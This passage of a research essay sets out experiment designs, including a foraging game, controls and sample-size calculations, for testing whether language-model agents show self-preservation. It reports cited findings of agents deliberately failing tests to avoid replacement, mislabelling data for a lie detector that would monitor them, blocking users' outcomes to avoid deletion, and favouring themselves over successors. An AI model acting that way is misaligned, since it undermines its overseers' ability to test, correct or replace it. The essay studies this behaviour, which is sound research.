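An experimenter could also show the forager a neighbour's energy readings under the label "your energy". Every explanation predicts that the forager will follow the readings at first, because it has no other source of information. The predictions differ once the forager eats and its reported energy falls because the neighbour has gone hungry. An agent that tracks how its actions affect its body should soon distrust the readings, while one that is continuing a story about hunger can use any plausible series. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* includes a similar mismatch, in which the model reads a plausible prediction that belongs to a different action. Noticing the mismatch would still indicate skill more than a wish to live.

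Other studies change whether a decision affects the agent itself. Zhang and colleagues had agents label transcripts to train a lie detector. The agents mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the agents themselves, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. In another pair of scenarios, agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not. The assigned work was the same within each pair, so the need to finish a task can't easily explain these differences.

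A third comparison had the opposite result. Agents resisted a cost cut in 51% of episodes when the cut would remove them, and in 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool. Without the comparison to the tool, the 51% would have looked like strong evidence of self-preservation.

The task can influence a model's choices more than the self does in other settings too. When Lu and colleagues added a passage about the importance of the mission to their shutdown scenarios, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4%. A passage about the model's own value raised it only to 14.6%. However, the mission passage also included a warning that the model would "become nothing", so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mission.

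Migliarini and colleagues gave each model the same decision in two roles, as the current system and as its proposed replacement. Of the 23 models, 13 favoured themselves in more than 40% of scenarios. Each model also judged the decision as an outsider. These judgments mostly matched the ones made as the proposed replacement, so the inconsistency came mainly from models opposing replacement when they were the current system. But a model might defend the current system only because it was assigned that role.

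### Endings that someone can undo

Telling the agent that someone will restore it from a backup gives it less to lose by dying. If it prefers to continue, it should then make less effort to avoid death. An agent that cares only about its task should also make less effort if the restored copy could finish the work, so the prompt has to say separately what will happen to the task.

Zhang and colleagues came close to this control when they replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode that kept the agent's settings and data. Self-preserving agents then blocked the outcome their user wanted in 12% of episodes, down from 24%. Cases where the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of episodes, while those where it cited the task stayed at 12%. This is good evidence that the agent's fate can matter apart from its work, but it also fits the story explanation, since deletion is more dramatic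 than a restricted mode. Blocking fell by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

How a successor is described can have a similar effect. When Migliarini and colleagues called the new system a "finetuned version" of the old one, Qwen3-30B's self-favouring rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% without reasoning, and from 33.2% to 16.7% with reasoning.

An experimenter can find out which part of an agent makes its behaviour persist by restoring one part at a time. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a design in which the experimenter edits an agent's self-description, lets the agent collect memories, then restores the original description and keeps the memories. If the old behaviour returns, it depended on the description, but if the new behaviour persists, the memories are sustaining it.

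### Changing the controller

The experimenter can run a simple foraging rule, such as walking to any visible food, on the same maps. If the rule keeps the forager alive as long as a language model does, survival alone is not evidence that the model has anything the rule lacks. Language models do not always beat fixed rules. In *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026), a fixed policy reduced loneliness in a simulated population by 6.0%, while two versions that consulted a language model reduced it by 5.4% and 4.2%.

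Knowing the best possible result also helps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared an agent's route through each grid with the shortest one. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared a language-model agent with living animals and found that the agent was often reckless around a predator, even though it mentioned keeping its distance in its reasoning. The most useful evidence for the forager would be that it adapts its behaviour as its energy falls, which the simple rule does not do.

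Another swap compares a base model with the chat-trained version of the same model. If the model learned to act for survival from general text, the base version should already do so. If it learned this in later training, only the chat version should. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so both versions need a few example turns, and those examples must not show an agent protecting itself.

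Comparing the base and chat versions of a model requires more than one prompt. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that a chat-trained model's rate of denying consciousness varied by 89.6 percentage points across five ways of framing the question, and that this sensitivity had grown during training. A badly chosen prompt could make the chat version look more or less concerned with survival than the base version.

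Later training can produce such behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. When placed at a university help desk, the model recommended keeping itself available during an account migration, although the user had repeatedly asked for just a short incident note. This doesn't establish where ordinary models get the tendency. Finding that out would require putting both versions of one model into a world where agents starve.

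### One design in full

One experiment can test the wording and the hint together. The forager has 20 turns to collect a token from a square marked Q. Entering the square completes the task but also ends the forager. In Masumori and Ikegami's poison trials, the agents probably died before reaching the treasure. Here the token counts even though the forager ends, so staying off the square protects only the forager. The result of each run is whether the forager stayed off.

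The prompt uses either the death wording or the neutral wording. It also either states the rule about the Q square or leaves the forager to work it out from the logs of three earlier foragers, which had no task and stepped on a Q square by chance. Each log ends with "died" or "closed", to match the wording, without giving the cause. When the prompt states the rule, the logs are the same length as in the other version but show foragers crossing ordinary squares.

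| Reason for staying off the square | Death wording, stated | Neutral wording, stated | Death wording, discovered | Neutral wording, discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words call up a survival story | Often | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| The stated rule is a hint | Often | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| The agent must keep running to finish its task | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| The model prefers to continue | Often | Often | Often | Often |

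The last column has a practical problem, because a forager may enter the square without having worked out what the square does. *Show-Harness* (2026) crossed the same two factors in a robot-control task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well with arbitrary symbols for its movements as with meaningful names, as long as the prompt explained what each symbol did. Without the explanations, it succeeded in 1 of 20 trials, and 23.3% of its guesses about the symbols were right.

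The experimenter should therefore ask the model, in a separate call with the same prompt and logs, what happens to a forager on a Q square. If many answers are wrong, the logs need to be clearer. Dropping the runs with wrong answers would leave a selected group that isn't comparable with the others. A fifth condition, with a harmless square, would show how often the forager misses the token by mistake.

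Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a drop from 80% to 50% in how often the forager stays off. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and asks for an 80% chance of finding one this large if it exists. The corresponding constants are 1.96 and 0.84, and the average of the two rates is 0.65:

```
n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.50)]² / (0.80 - 0.50)²
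  = [1.322 + 0.538]² / 0.09
  = 38.4, so 39 runs per condition
```

The four conditions need 156 runs in total. Fisher's exact test, used earlier on the six-trial results, is stricter and would need about 45 runs per condition.

It takes more runs to show that the wording matters more when the prompt states the rule. Suppose neutral words lower the rate from 80% to 50% when the rule is stated, and the rate is 50% under both wordings when the forager has to discover it. The uncertainty of all four rates now enters the calculation:

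```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 0.30²
  = 79.3, so 80 runs per condition
```

Testing each wording with only one sentence would also be risky, because any difference might come from incidental details of phrasing. Migliarini and colleagues built their 1,000 scenarios by combining 23 system prompts, 29 user prompts and 55 ways of asking for a decision.

### What counts as one run

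The 39 runs have to be 39 separate worlds, each with a new forager. Steps within a run are not separate evidence, because the forager carries its position, energy and notes from one step to the next. If any two steps in a run have a correlation of r, then m steps are worth

```
m / (1 + (m - 1) × r)
20 steps, r = 0.5:  20 / 10.5 = about 2
```

independent observations. A forager that writes "avoid the Q square" on its second turn and obeys the note for the other 18 has made roughly one decision.

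The actions of agents that share a world are also not independent. One early attack can set off a series of reprisals, and twenty attacks with a single cause should not be counted as twenty separate signs of aggression. A TerraLingua run can include many generations, but the researchers counted each run as one observation, which gave them five per condition.

Several of these studies take care not to count related runs as independent evidence. Chen and Chen branched each simulated life in several ways but grouped all branches of a life together when estimating uncertainty. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues scored some runs up to 20 times, each time treating a different tool as the right one, and grouped those scores in the same way. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) ran each trial in a new session with no memory and checked that no hidden system prompt was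 present. The forager's maps should also vary, because 39 repeats on one map show only what the model does on that map.

### What behaviour leaves open

If the forager stayed off the square in about 80% of runs under all four conditions, the story, hint and task explanations would fit the results poorly, and a preference for continuing would be the best explanation. It would still be unclear whether the need to continue was the forager's own.

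A functionalist could say that the forager has a need, because it has a state that makes it avoid its end however that end is described. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency counts against this, because the language model keeps running whether or not the forager enters the square. More runs wouldn't settle the disagreement, since both sides accept the result. Someone who favours the role-play account could also accept it and say that the model plays a cautious character very consistently.

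Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by what the agent does and make no claim about intent. Migliarini and colleagues likewise say that their rate measures choices, not the motives behind them.

A forager that walks onto the square every time would be no easier to interpret, because it might have no preference for continuing or might have one that obedience outweighs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself in only 3.5% of Migliarini and colleagues' scenarios, the lowest rate of any model. When they tested it under its own name, it accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. They suggest that its low rate may reflect too much deference rather than good judgement.

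Behaviour is an even weaker guide to continuity. Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and received the full record of the earlier ones. The chain did as well as the single agent. These scores are compatible with counting the chain as one agent, if text can carry an agent forward, or as eight, if an agent is tied to a single session.
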